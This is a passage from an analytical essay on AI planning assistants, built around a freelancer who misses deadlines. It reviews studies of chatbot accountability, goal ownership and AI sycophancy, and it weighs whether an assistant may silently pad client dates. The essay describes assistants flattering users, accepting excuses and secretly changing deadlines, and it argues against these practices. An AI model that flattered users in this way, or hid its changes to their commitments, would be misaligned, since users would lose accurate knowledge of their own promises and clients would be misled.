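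The ten-day target has a drawback in the second case, because Maya will miss it every time. She may start to ignore it, or feel that she has failed even though she delivered the work when the client expected it. The assistant could then try moving the target to thirteen days and check whether her finishing time changes.

The separation also depends on Maya still working towards the target when she knows the forecast. The walking study is encouraging because people could see both the seven-day goal and their skips, and still tried not to use the skips. But those skips were for emergencies, and nobody had told the participants that they would probably need them. If Maya begins to treat the client's date as her own deadline, her work will start to overrun the thirteen-day forecast as well, and adding more days for the client would restart the loop.

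## Whether an AI can hold people to their plans

An ambitious target does Maya little good if nothing happens when she ignores it. People often tell someone else about their targets, such as a colleague who will ask on Wednesday evening how the draft is going. Psychologists call the expectation of having to answer for oneself *accountability*. An assistant could easily ask the same question every Wednesday, but Maya may not care what she tells a piece of software.

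### Answering to a chatbot

Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, tested whether people do care. They asked 517 employed adults, nearly all in Britain or the United States, to set three career goals for the coming month, and randomly assigned them to one of three methods:

- typing in the goals with no help
- spending at least 20 minutes on written questions about their work and priorities, then typing in the goals
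- discussing similar topics for about 22 minutes with "Leon", a career coach running on the language model Claude Sonnet, and working out the goals together

Two weeks later, the participants rated their progress and how accountable they felt, both on scales from 1 to 7.

| | No help | Written questions | Leon |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 105 | 111 | 107 |
| Progress | 3.02 | 3.34 | 3.45 |
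| Accountability | 2.90 | 3.18 | 3.32 |

Leon's users reported more progress than people who had no help. The difference means that a randomly chosen Leon user would report more progress than a randomly chosen person from the no-help group about 59% of the time. But Leon's users did not clearly make more progress than people who answered the written questions, so much of the benefit may come from spending twenty minutes thinking about their goals.

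Straight after setting their goals, Leon's users felt more accountable than people who had answered the written questions, scoring 0.51 points higher. Across these two groups, each extra point of accountability went with 0.29 points more progress. Multiplying the two figures gives the researchers' estimate that accountability contributed about 0.15 points of progress. The researchers had also thought that a conversation might lead people to goals closer to their own interests and values, but all three groups scored about the same on that.

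Accountability is therefore the best-supported explanation of what the conversation added, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers randomly assigned who had the conversation, but not how accountable people felt. Some people may have felt more accountable and made more progress because they already meant to work hard. Accountability also didn't clearly explain the difference between using Leon and getting no help.

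The feeling was also mild. Immediately after the conversation, Leon's users averaged just under 4 out of 7, which is about neutral on whether anyone would hold them to their goals. Two weeks later their average had fallen to 3.32, no longer clearly above the written-questions group. The trial tested only one conversation, so it can't show whether regular check-ins would sustain or weaken the feeling, or whether people would still use Leon after six months. The final analysis also left out more than a third of the people originally assigned. Many of them had quit during the compulsory 20 minutes of written questions, so those who remained in that group may have been unusually patient.

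### After the first conversation

Some people do report to software without being asked. In *Having Lunch Now* (2026), Abbas, Wohn and colleagues gave 12 graduate students a chatbot called PITCH for two weeks. It asked about their plans each morning and followed up each evening. Five students also sent it updates in between. One wrote that three tasks were finished and added "having lunch now". But the students left PITCH's last message unanswered in about a third of the 336 conversations. The study used GPT-4 in October 2024, so newer chatbots may be less clumsy than PITCH was.

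Shah, Lalwani and Salam (2026), in *GROW*, gave 30 undergraduates an AI coach that helped them set goals, put check-ins in their calendars and sent email reminders. The students had to use it for four days and could then choose whether to continue for another three. Eleven carried on daily, eleven used it less often and eight stopped. Those who cut back mostly blamed their workload, including midterm exams. That is a problem for a planning assistant, because plans are most likely to slip in busy weeks.

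The students also disagreed about what the coach was. One compared it to "a friend who keeps me in check". Another said it was a robot and was not "gonna judge or care". Believing that the coach won't judge or care makes it easier to admit a lapse but gives a person less reason to avoid one. Most students rated the coach as helpful for their goals, though Shah and colleagues had no comparison group.

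A plan can also fail because it was never realistic. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Your plan may succeed, but what about failure?*, interviewed 14 people while they used ChatGPT to plan long-term projects such as losing weight or learning film-making. Participants liked having a large goal divided into steps, but complained that the plans were generic and idealised, and that ChatGPT didn't follow up or adapt. One said the plan was "not real-life enough" and needed to reflect their actual free time. Another was due to reach their destination at night, but got an itinerary that assumed a daytime arrival.

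The complaint about follow-up arose partly because the researchers had turned off ChatGPT's memory and each session lasted about two hours. Agents such as Dots can now remember a plan and return to it unprompted. But follow-up wouldn't make an idealised plan work, because reminders can't make up for too few hours. Wang and Liu recommend that planning tools point out where a plan is likely to fail and suggest what to do then. A holding plan can do both without changing the Friday date.

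### Whose goal it is

In Schimpf and colleagues' trial, people chose their own goals, and the researchers had instructed Leon not to impose any. An assistant that writes the goals may lose some of the benefit. Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) write in *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* that people act more on goals they set themselves than on AI-written ones, even when the latter are "equally relevant" and better formulated. They cite an experiment by Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026), reported in *Optimized but Unowned*.

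Chi and colleagues recruited 470 American adults who hadn't made New Year's resolutions and asked them to write at least 100 words about the past year. Half, chosen at random, then wrote three goals of their own. GPT-5.2 wrote three goals for each of the others based on their accounts of the year, and they had to retype these word for word so that both groups did some typing.

| | Own goals | AI-written goals |
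|---|---|---|
| Quality, as scored by another AI model (1–5) | 3.70 | 4.69 |
| Feeling that the goals are one's own (1–7) | 6.22 | 4.19 |
| Commitment (1–7) | 6.05 | 4.53 |
| "This goal reflects what I truly want" (1–7) | 6.30 | 4.92 |
| Acted on at least two goals within two weeks | 72.8% | 46.6% |

The last row covers the 332 people who returned after two weeks and relies on their own reports. They counted as having acted on a goal if they had taken one concrete step. People also remembered their own goals better than the AI's, although the AI's contained more numbers and dates to remember.

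Chi and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to ownership. But the fourth row suggests a simpler explanation, that GPT-5.2 often guessed wrong about what people wanted. The AI's goals were scored as "equally relevant", but not by the people who had to pursue them. People probably do less about a goal they don't much want, whoever wrote it. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because nobody in the AI group could reject or edit a goal. A cleaner test would let everyone choose their own goals and have the AI reword half of them.

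Maya has already chosen her goal, so the result applies more to what the assistant adds. If the assistant shows her the record and she picks Tuesday as her target, the date is her own, and she may work harder to meet it than if the assistant had worked it out for her. She may also put less effort into a holding plan with five writing sessions that she had no part in choosing. Users with little confidence in their own abilities may need the most care. In Chi and colleagues' experiment, the loss of ownership was about 55% larger for them than for confident people, and they are probably also more likely to ask an assistant for help.

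Molinaro and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, recommend that AI systems propose goals and that people revise and endorse them. They also recommend that the system record which goals came from the user and which it inferred. For Maya, that would prevent a date the assistant once suggested from later being treated as her promise. Reminders could also use her own words. Chi and colleagues cite earlier research in which people completed more daily tasks when the reminder was a recording of their own voice instead of a generic alert.

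### Postponing and giving up

To hold people to a plan, an assistant has to decide when they have strayed from it. Halder, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *How do people plan digitally*, followed 24,265 tasks that 957 new users entered in Structured, a daily planning app, over six weeks. The study describes the kind of planning behavior an AI assistant would have to deal with, though it didn't test one.

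| What happened to the task | Share |
|---|---|
| Completed without being moved | 26.4% |
| Completed after being moved at least once | 23.1% |
| Abandoned | 32.0% |
| Still open after six weeks | 18.5% |

Nearly half of the completed tasks had been moved first, and tasks that people moved more often were, if anything, slightly more likely to get done. Halder and colleagues think this is because people move the tasks they still intend to do and stop touching the ones they have given up on, not because moving a task helps. Recurring tasks, which the app may move automatically, also inflate the counts. Even so, an assistant that treated every postponement as a failure would often be wrong. It might do better to ask about tasks that nobody has touched for a while, because when people abandoned a task, they usually did so within about ten days.

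Most timed tasks that people completed were also late, typically by about an hour, although some users may have finished on time and ticked the task off later. People abandoned 62% of tasks that they had assigned only to a day, compared with 32% of those with a set time. This is weak evidence that the assistant should give every task a time, because only 416 tasks had no time, and people may leave the time off when they aren't serious about a task.

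### Too strict or too agreeable

Accountability might get Maya to write on Wednesday if it comes soon enough. Without an outline, writing left her 1 unit worse off than putting it off. Suppose the assistant will ask her that evening whether she wrote, and she would feel 1.5 units of embarrassment if she had to admit she didn't. Writing is now the better choice. If the assistant asked on Friday instead, she would count the embarrassment at only half, or 0.75 units, and would still put the work off.

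But she can ignore the question. If that causes her only 0.5 units of guilt, she will neither write nor reply. A stricter assistant doesn't help, because it makes admitting a lapse more unpleasant without making silence any harder. If she stays silent, the assistant may also not find out in time to warn the client. A colleague is harder to ignore, because Maya will run into him in the corridor.

An agreeable assistant fails in the opposite way. If it tells Maya every time she postpones that tomorrow is a fresh start, admitting a lapse has no consequences for her, and the evening question has no effect.

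PITCH provides a little evidence about how people respond to pressure. Students used each of two versions for a week. One version pursued a specific aim in each conversation, such as mindfulness or uninterrupted work, while the other asked more generally about the day. With the specific version, students accepted more suggestions (10.5% of their turns, compared with 6.6%) but also refused more (3.7%, compared with 1.2%). Abbas and colleagues report that when one student was unwell, PITCH still proposed distraction-free time for later. Another student, who disliked breaks, told it not to "generalize productivity for me". Students gave reasons for many of their refusals, and an assistant that can't accept a good reason will soon annoy people.

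These studies were short and had few participants, and the researchers didn't measure shame, so the results don't show that strict assistants cause it. That worry rests mainly on research that didn't involve AI, such as evidence that people with strict plans may give up after one miss. If an assistant has the same effect, the most likely sign is that users stop opening it.

There is more direct evidence that assistants can be too agreeable. One GROW student said that the coach "always agrees with me" and wished it asked more questions, though another liked being encouraged even after forgetting to do things. One of Wang and Liu's participants would have found ChatGPT more believable if it had given fewer compliments. When a PITCH user skipped a planned trip to a farmers' market and cleaned a room instead, the chatbot replied that cleaning could be mindful too. That was harmless on a Saturday,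 but if Maya spent a Wednesday tidying her files, the same reply would give her an excuse she hadn't thought of.

Researchers call this tendency to tell users what they want to hear *sycophancy*. In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends, yet they trusted the model more. The experiments didn't directly test procrastination, and an excuse for missing a deadline may work differently because Maya will often know it is an excuse. But if people also prefer an assistant that accepts their excuses, a company that relies on user ratings will tend to build one.

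An assistant could avoid both faults by asking what has changed since Monday. If the client's figures are late, the plan should change. If Maya just doesn't feel like writing, she could have foreseen that, and the assistant could suggest half an hour on the data section before she decides. It can then record her choice without praise or reproach. This seems sensible, but it is a guess about what would work.

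### Comparing the two plans

None of these studies compared accommodating and holding plans made by the same assistant. The PITCH study had the closest design, because the same people used two versions of one agent, but the versions differed in what they talked about, not in whether they moved a date. The walking study with emergency skip days tested plans closer to these two kinds, but it didn't use an AI.

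A trial could randomly assign freelancers like Maya to one of three versions of an assistant. The first would keep the date they state and check in on the day the work is scheduled. The second would set a later date based on their record, and the third would show them the record and let them choose. The trial would need to run for several months, since any drift towards later and later dates would take a few reports to appear. If two versions differed as little as Leon and the written questions did, researchers would also need roughly 2,450 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

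The result could depend on which outcome the researchers measure. Counting the share of deadlines met would favour the accommodating plan, because its deadlines are later. It would be fairer to measure how long each report took from the day the freelancer accepted the job, how good it was, and whether the client received it on the date promised. The researchers would also have to follow up the people who stopped using the assistant. Otherwise, a strict version could appear to work well only because everyone who was struggling had quit.

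## What the assistant should disclose, and to whom

In one version of such a trial, the assistant would show freelancers their own records. It could also use the records without showing them, or mention them only when someone asks. For Maya's report, the assistant could follow at least five policies, all starting from the same record of four deadlines met out of ten.

| Policy | What happens when Maya says "Friday" | What Maya knows |
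|---|---|---|
| Silent adjustment | The assistant offers the client Tuesday and leaves "Friday: due to client" in her calendar | Nothing |
| General notice at set-up | The same, but months ago she accepted a notice that the assistant may change dates in light of past activity | That it changes some dates, but not which |
| Disclosure each time | The assistant offers Tuesday and tells her so, with the reason | The change and the reason |
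| Disclosure on request | The assistant offers Tuesday and explains if she asks | Whatever she thinks to ask about |
| Prior permission | The assistant offers Tuesday only if she has agreed to changes of this kind | The rule she agreed to, and perhaps each use of it |

If the assistant tells Maya about each change, she is fully informed, but she may read the message after the client has received Tuesday's date, when she can no longer prevent the change. If it asks her permission in advance, she can refuse, but she may not know what it did in a particular week.

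### A clock set five minutes fast

Some people set the kitchen clock five minutes fast so that they leave the house on time. The clock is wrong, but nobody has deceived them, because they set it themselves and can check their phones. If Maya's partner secretly set the clock fast, she might get to the station just as reliably, but she would have good reason to feel tricked.

When people know a clock is five minutes fast, they subtract the five minutes, which makes it less useful. To avoid this, Maya could ask her partner to set the clock anywhere from zero to ten minutes fast without telling her the figure. She would then be unsure of the time, but at her own request.

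Hidden slack could work in the same way. With an outline, Maya writes on Wednesday if finishing by Friday is worth 10, and puts the work off if she knows the client expects nothing until Tuesday, which lowers the value to 8. Suppose she agrees that the assistant may offer some clients a later date without telling her which. If *q* is the chance that this client has the later date, finishing by Friday is worth 10 − 2*q* to her, and on Wednesday her sum is

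−4.5 + ½(10 − 2*q*) = 0.5 − *q*.

She writes as long as *q* is below one half. The assistant could therefore add hidden slack to four reports in ten, and she would still start all ten on Wednesday. If it added slack to six in ten, to match how often she has been late, she would put off all ten.

This arrangement suits train times better than client deadlines, because Maya can find the client's date in her sent mail and needs to know what she promised when the client calls. Her permission to pad dates doesn't extend to padding a restaurant budget, or to misleading other people. Someone who sets her kitchen clock five minutes fast still subtracts the five minutes when a neighbour asks the time, because the neighbour hasn't agreed to a misleading clock.

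Another difficulty with asking permission in advance is that the people who might gain most from slack are the most likely to refuse it. Maya would probably agree if she were sophisticated about her lapses, but if she were naive about them, she would see no need. The assistant should still ask first, though it can choose a better time than the day she installs it, such as the week after a late report. It should also make refusing easy, because people sometimes accept this kind of offer for poor reasons, as did the gym members who took both contracts to exercise more and contracts to exercise less.

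### The case for saying nothing

The best argument for silence is that a forecast may discourage the person who hears it, and even slight discouragement could keep Maya from writing on Wednesday. This kind of tact is probably familiar to most people. A supervisor who expects a nervous student to need until June may say only "Let's aim for May", and he seems considerate.

Constant disclosure would also be a nuisance. Kadaboina's app uses predicted responses to decide when to send a reminder, and few users would want a second notification explaining why the first came at ten instead of nine. A change like that doesn't leave the user with a false belief, and she can see the new time and move the reminder if it annoys her.

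The supervisor quietly makes room for June in his own plans, but he doesn't tell the student that the examiners expect the thesis in May when they have agreed to June. Maya's assistant misleads her in that way if it leaves "Friday: due to client" in her calendar after offering the client Tuesday. It could keep the ambitious date honestly by labelling it "my target" and showing the client's date elsewhere on the page. She might then relax, which is the risk that silence was meant to avoid.

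But silence carries the same risk, because it works only until Maya finds out, and sooner or later a client will mention Tuesday. She will then have reason to doubt every deadline in her calendar, including those the assistant never changed, and she may start late on a report that really is due on Friday.

### What Maya loses if nobody tells her

Maya can't correct a mistake she doesn't know about. Suppose four of her six late reports were waiting for clients' figures. Leaving those four out, she delivered four of six reports on time. That is 67%, above the 60% chance needed for promising Friday to make sense, and this week the figures have already arrived. She could explain this in one sentence if the assistant showed her why it preferred Tuesday. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* makes a more general version of this argument. It defends publishing the Model Spec, the company's description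 of how its models should behave, partly on the ground that people can challenge an AI's treatment of them only if they know the reasons behind it.

Checking a forecast's accuracy also misses some mistakes. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients who are dying of cancer, so it uses a statistical model to reserve the treatment for those with the longest predicted survival. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, but those tumours also respond best to radiotherapy. The hospital therefore withdraws treatment from the patients it would have helped. They die earlier as a result, and the model appears to predict deaths better than before.

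An assistant could make the same mistake if it used its forecast to decide where to help. Suppose Maya writes ten routine and ten difficult reports a year, and the assistant clears a Wednesday for each. It notices that the difficult ones are usually late, so it stops clearing Wednesdays for them and gives the clients for those reports later dates. The score below is the chance that the forecast ranks a report finished by its original date above one that wasn't.

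| | Routine reports finished by the original date | Difficult reports finished by the original date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with all twenty | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 71% |
| Help with routine ones only | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 85% |

Maya finishes three fewer reports by the original date, and the forecast looks much better. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in a simple setting where a treatment is either given or withheld, a model can score well after it comes into use whether it does harm or good. They also show that if a forecast's probabilities are equally accurate before and after people start acting on it, the forecast is useless for decisions, because it hasn't changed any outcomes. Their results come from theory and simulation in medicine, but the same arithmetic applies here. If the assistant had told Maya that it no longer cleared Wednesdays for difficult reports, she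 would probably have objected within a month.

Hidden slack also keeps her from learning whether she meets her standards. Her clients are content and nothing seems late, so by December she may believe she has become punctual. She might then take on a third client, or promise someone "Friday" over coffee, when no software is there to change the date. As with the restaurant budget that drifted to £280, the assistant has changed her standard without her choosing a new one. She might be happy to deliver on Tuesdays and charge accordingly, but she can't decide that if she thinks she delivers on Fridays.

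### Knowing that an AI has made a prediction

Maya learns from a general notice that forecasts exist, but not what they are. Naito and Shirado (2026) put 1,305 people in roughly that position in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, using a version of Newcomb's paradox, a thought experiment about a being that predicts people's choices.

Each participant saw two boxes, A and B, and could take both or only Box B. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. Participants learned that the AI had already predicted their choice, but not what the prediction was. The contents of the boxes could no longer change.

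Taking both boxes pays $1 more than taking only Box B, whatever Box B holds. Someone who takes only Box B is therefore acting as though the choice could affect, or at least reveal, what the AI predicted. In a comparison group, a random device filled the box and nobody mentioned prediction. A third study replaced the boxes with three imagined situations. In one, a freelancing platform gives priority for a well-paid task to people it predicts will apply only for that task, and the participant must decide whether to also apply for a smaller, guaranteed task.

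| Study | Participants | No prediction | AI prediction | Human expert's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Boxes | 200 | 26% | 41% | – |
| 2. Boxes, no contact with the AI beforehand | 601 (with the row below) | 15.3% | 45% | – |
| 2. Boxes, after some contact | – | 15.3% | 42% | – |
| 3. Imagined situations | 303 | 10.6% | 26.7% | 36.6% |

The percentages are the share of people who took only Box B or made the equivalent choice. Across the first two studies, mentioning an AI's prediction multiplied the odds of that choice by 3.39. The contact in the second study was a chat with a bot instructed to make people feel "Understood" and "Predicted", and to finish by announcing that it knew what they would do. The chat made no difference, so the words "AI system" were apparently enough to produce the effect. People who knew more about AI were more likely to take only Box B, so ignorance of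 the technology doesn't explain the result. Human experts had a somewhat larger effect than the AI.

No AI predicted anything in these experiments. In the first study, for example, the "prediction" was always that the person would take only Box B, because the researchers had fixed it in advance. People who took only Box B received $3 when they could have had $4 by taking both boxes. If the fixed prediction had been that they would take both, they would have received nothing when they could have had $1. Naito and Shirado therefore put the loss in earnings at 10.7% to 42.9%, compared with everybody taking both boxes.

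The participants' reasoning is less clear. Naito and Shirado suggest that many treated their choice as evidence of what the AI had already predicted. On that reasoning, if *p* is the AI's accuracy, taking only Box B is worth 3*p* on average and taking both is worth 1 + 3(1 − *p*), so Box B alone is better only when *p* is above two-thirds. In the second study, participants on average thought the AI would be right about 62% or 63% of the time, with little difference between those who took one box and those who took both. For the average participant, taking both was therefore better even on this reasoning. Some people may have felt vaguely that it is unwise to defy a prediction. Others may just have been confused, since 15% to 26% left the dollar behind even when a random device filled the box.

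In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the AI's prediction after each one. The AI always predicted one box for half of them and two boxes for the rest.

- When it always predicted one box, the share of people taking one box stayed about the same.
- When it always predicted two, that share fell steadily, but in the last round it was still 30.6%. This was twice the 15.3% in the second study's random groups.

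Overall, the AI's apparent accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although the "predictions" never changed. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. A simpler explanation for most of the rise is that people who kept opening an empty Box B learned to take the certain dollar as well. They were then behaving as predicted, but also earning more. The 30.6% is more striking, because it means some people still gave up the dollar after several rounds in which Box B was always empty. However, the comparison with 15.3% is between different studies, and the second study had only one round.

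These experiments show that just knowing about a prediction can change what people do. They don't show that predicting a lapse causes one, because no participant had a plan to keep or a temptation to resist, and in the first three studies nobody saw the forecast before choosing. If Maya reacted to a general notice as these participants did, she might work harder to seem reliable. She might also refuse a useful precaution, such as having a note to the client ready, because she thought reliable people don't need one. Either way, the notice would influence her without giving her anything specific to check or correct.

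### Telling people their risk

A trial in alcohol recovery is designed to study what happens when people do see the forecast. Wyant, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Engagement, Trust, and Clinical Benefit of AI-Generated Recovery Support Messages*, describe a plan to recruit 304 American adults with moderate to severe alcohol use disorder who have recently stopped drinking and want to abstain. Participants answer daily surveys and share their location for 17 weeks. From the second week, they receive a daily message written by a language model, which draws on a forecast of whether they will drink in the next day. The researchers vary four features of the message:

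- the person's chance of a lapse that day, and whether it has risen or fallen over two weeks
- an important reason for that estimate, such as craving or stress
- a suggested activity for the day that suits the risk
- a tone that matches the person's own stated preference, or else somebody else's

Each of the four features is either present or absent, so there are 16 kinds of message, and about 19 people receive each. Because the researchers vary the features independently, they can still compare the 152 people who see their probability with the 152 who don't.

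The design distinguishes between disclosing a forecast, a reason for it, and a recommendation based on it. Maya's assistant could tell her "You have a 40% chance of finishing by Friday", or "You tend to start late when two clients' work falls in the same week", or just "Write the data section this morning". The last uses the forecast without revealing it. The second may be the most useful to her, since it is the one she can dispute. But a reason here is any factor that changed the estimate, whether or not it is a cause. The trial's threshold for an important factor is also low, since one that raised a 40% risk to a little over 42% would count.

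Wyant and colleagues give grounds for expecting either result. Research on other automated systems suggests that explanations can increase trust and help people understand themselves, but also that too much detail can undermine confidence, for instance by exposing errors. Losing confidence in a forecast because she spotted an error in it would be good for Maya.

Enrolment was due to begin in December 2025, and the funding runs until July 2029, so the protocol contains no results. Its main measure is the number of days on which people engage with the messages. The researchers will also record drinking, which matters more here because people might check their number every morning and drink no less. The trial can't test silent adjustment, because every participant knows that the system forecasts lapses. Until the results arrive, the gym experiment is a better guide. In that experiment, a graph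 of past visits did not by itself change members' expectations. Maya may likewise hardly notice a figure of 40%, even though it might seem likely to crush her.

### What developers' own rules imply

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations "their instructions don't explicitly address", and a padded deadline may well be one. The revised Spec rests on five values, including honesty and human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises honesty as being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about". An assistant that has offered the client Tuesday isn't being truthful about what it did if its calendar entry implies otherwise. Supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to "understand,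 choose and act for themselves", which is hard to do for a user who doesn't know what her deadline is.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI recognises that a choice which "seems harder in the moment" may better serve a person's "deeper commitments", and lets the model point this out. On Wednesday morning, Maya's assistant could therefore remind her why she wanted to finish by Friday. But the model must not treat "its prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as a decision already made. This rule concerns what people would choose on reflection, so it doesn't forbid forecasting whether they will follow through. It does mean that the assistant can't justify a silent adjustment by assuming Maya would have agreed to Tuesday if she had thought about it, though it can ask her whether she agrees.

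Other parts of the Spec allow more discretion. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI wants GPT to use what it knows about a user silently or naturally where possible, without overriding the details of a request or revealing private information. That would let the assistant time a reminder to suit Maya's habits, but not change "Friday", which is a detail of her request. OpenAI also tells GPT not to get around a prohibition indirectly. If Maya has forbidden the assistant to offer Tuesday, it shouldn't prompt the client's assistant to propose that day.

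Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces a notice that the revision also changed the guidance on controlling and communicating side effects. Mowshowitz regrets that users can now explicitly override this principle. The change seems reasonable for Maya, since it lets her say once that she doesn't want to hear about every adjusted date. Mowshowitz's broader and more serious complaint is that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they teach a model little about difficult cases. Maya's case is difficult because being frank about her record might discourage her. Cornelißen (2026) also points out in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that the Spec describes intended behaviour, which OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect".

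Anthropic presents the constitution for its Claude models partly as advice on trade-offs, such as "balancing honesty with compassion" and protecting sensitive information. All three concerns apply to Maya's report, since the client needs an honest date, Maya may need some kindness, and her record is sensitive. Naming the trade-offs doesn't settle them. Microsoft's draft code is mainly about keeping people in control of far more powerful systems. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes it as a 37-page document meant to guide the company's models from 2027. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the code ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. By that standard, an assistant that Maya has told to leave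 client dates alone must leave them alone even when it expects her to be late.

None of these rules seems to require disclosure each time. For client dates, they fit best with prior permission, a visible mark on any date the assistant has changed, and an explanation one tap away. The mark matters because users who don't know a date was changed won't know to ask about it. For reminder times and similar details, an explanation on request is probably enough.

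### What to tell the client

The client hasn't agreed to be misled about dates. Suppose Maya has seen her record and still wants to promise the report by Friday, while her assistant expects her to finish it the following Tuesday. Whether the assistant may send the promise depends on whose statement it is. "I'll deliver by Friday", from Maya, expresses her decision, and if Marušić is right, she can sincerely make that promise against the odds. The assistant can't make that decision for her, so it can only forecast when she will finish. It may pass on her promise as hers, but it shouldn't add "You will definitely have it on Friday" in its own name. It also shouldn't say "I've checked her calendar and Friday works". Her calendar may allow it, since Wednesday is free, but the client would take the statement as reassurance that the assistant has no grounds to give.

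This distinction is easy to lose when the assistant writes from Maya's account, because the client sees one sender and may not know that software wrote the message. Maya should therefore approve any date that goes out under her name, one at a time or through a rule such as "add two working days to anything over ten hours".

The assistant can tell the client "Tuesday" without saying why. People in business offer dates without giving their work history, and nobody thinks this is dishonest. "I can have it to you by Tuesday" is accurate and gives the client what they need to plan. Adding that "Maya has missed six of her last ten deadlines", even if true, could lose her the job and hurt her chances of getting the next one. It might also be unfair if some of those reports were late because of other clients' files or a disability she has chosen not to mention. Under the guidance that Mowshowitz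 summarises, GPT shouldn't give away private information like her record.

The assistant may keep the reason private, but it may not invent one. If the client asks why Friday is impossible, the assistant would be lying if it said the figures need extra checking when they don't. It can truthfully say "Tuesday is the date Maya can commit to" once she has agreed to it. Maya could also tell the client that she is aiming for Friday and promises Tuesday. That gives the client a fair idea of the uncertainty without revealing anything about past reports, though a client in a hurry may remember only Friday.

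A harder case is when the client asks the assistant directly, "Will she really finish by Friday?" If the forecast is bad, the assistant can't honestly say yes. If it declined to discuss Maya's work habits only then, and said yes whenever the forecast was good, clients would soon learn that a refusal meant a bad forecast. To protect her record, the assistant has to give the same answer in good weeks and bad ones, such as "I can't speak for Maya on that, but I'll ask her to confirm the date." The drawback for Maya is that the assistant can't vouch for her even when she is well ahead, unless she tells it to.

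Once Maya has promised the client a report by Friday, the client is entitled to more information. If she has written nothing by Thursday afternoon, she should tell them, because it concerns their own report and they may still be able to postpone a meeting or find another writer. The assistant should press her to do this. It could send the message itself if she had agreed beforehand that it would whenever no draft existed by Thursday noon. The message should say only that the report will be late and when to expect it, since the client would have no use for her ten-report log.

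The same division applies within a household. If Maya and her partner are saving together for the £1,200 holiday, he has a claim to know that her share probably won't be ready by June, because his deposit is at stake too, but not to see a list of her dinners. The assistant still shouldn't message him behind her back. It can tell Maya that the June figure no longer looks right and offer to help her explain it to him.

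A client who has commissioned ten reports from Maya knows how many arrived on time, and that client's assistant may add slack to any date she gives. If Maya's assistant has already moved the date from Friday to Tuesday without saying so, and the client's assistant then moves it to Thursday, both have allowed for the same lateness. If Maya's assistant gave separate dates labelled "target" and "promised", the client's assistant could tell that the promised date already allowed for lateness.
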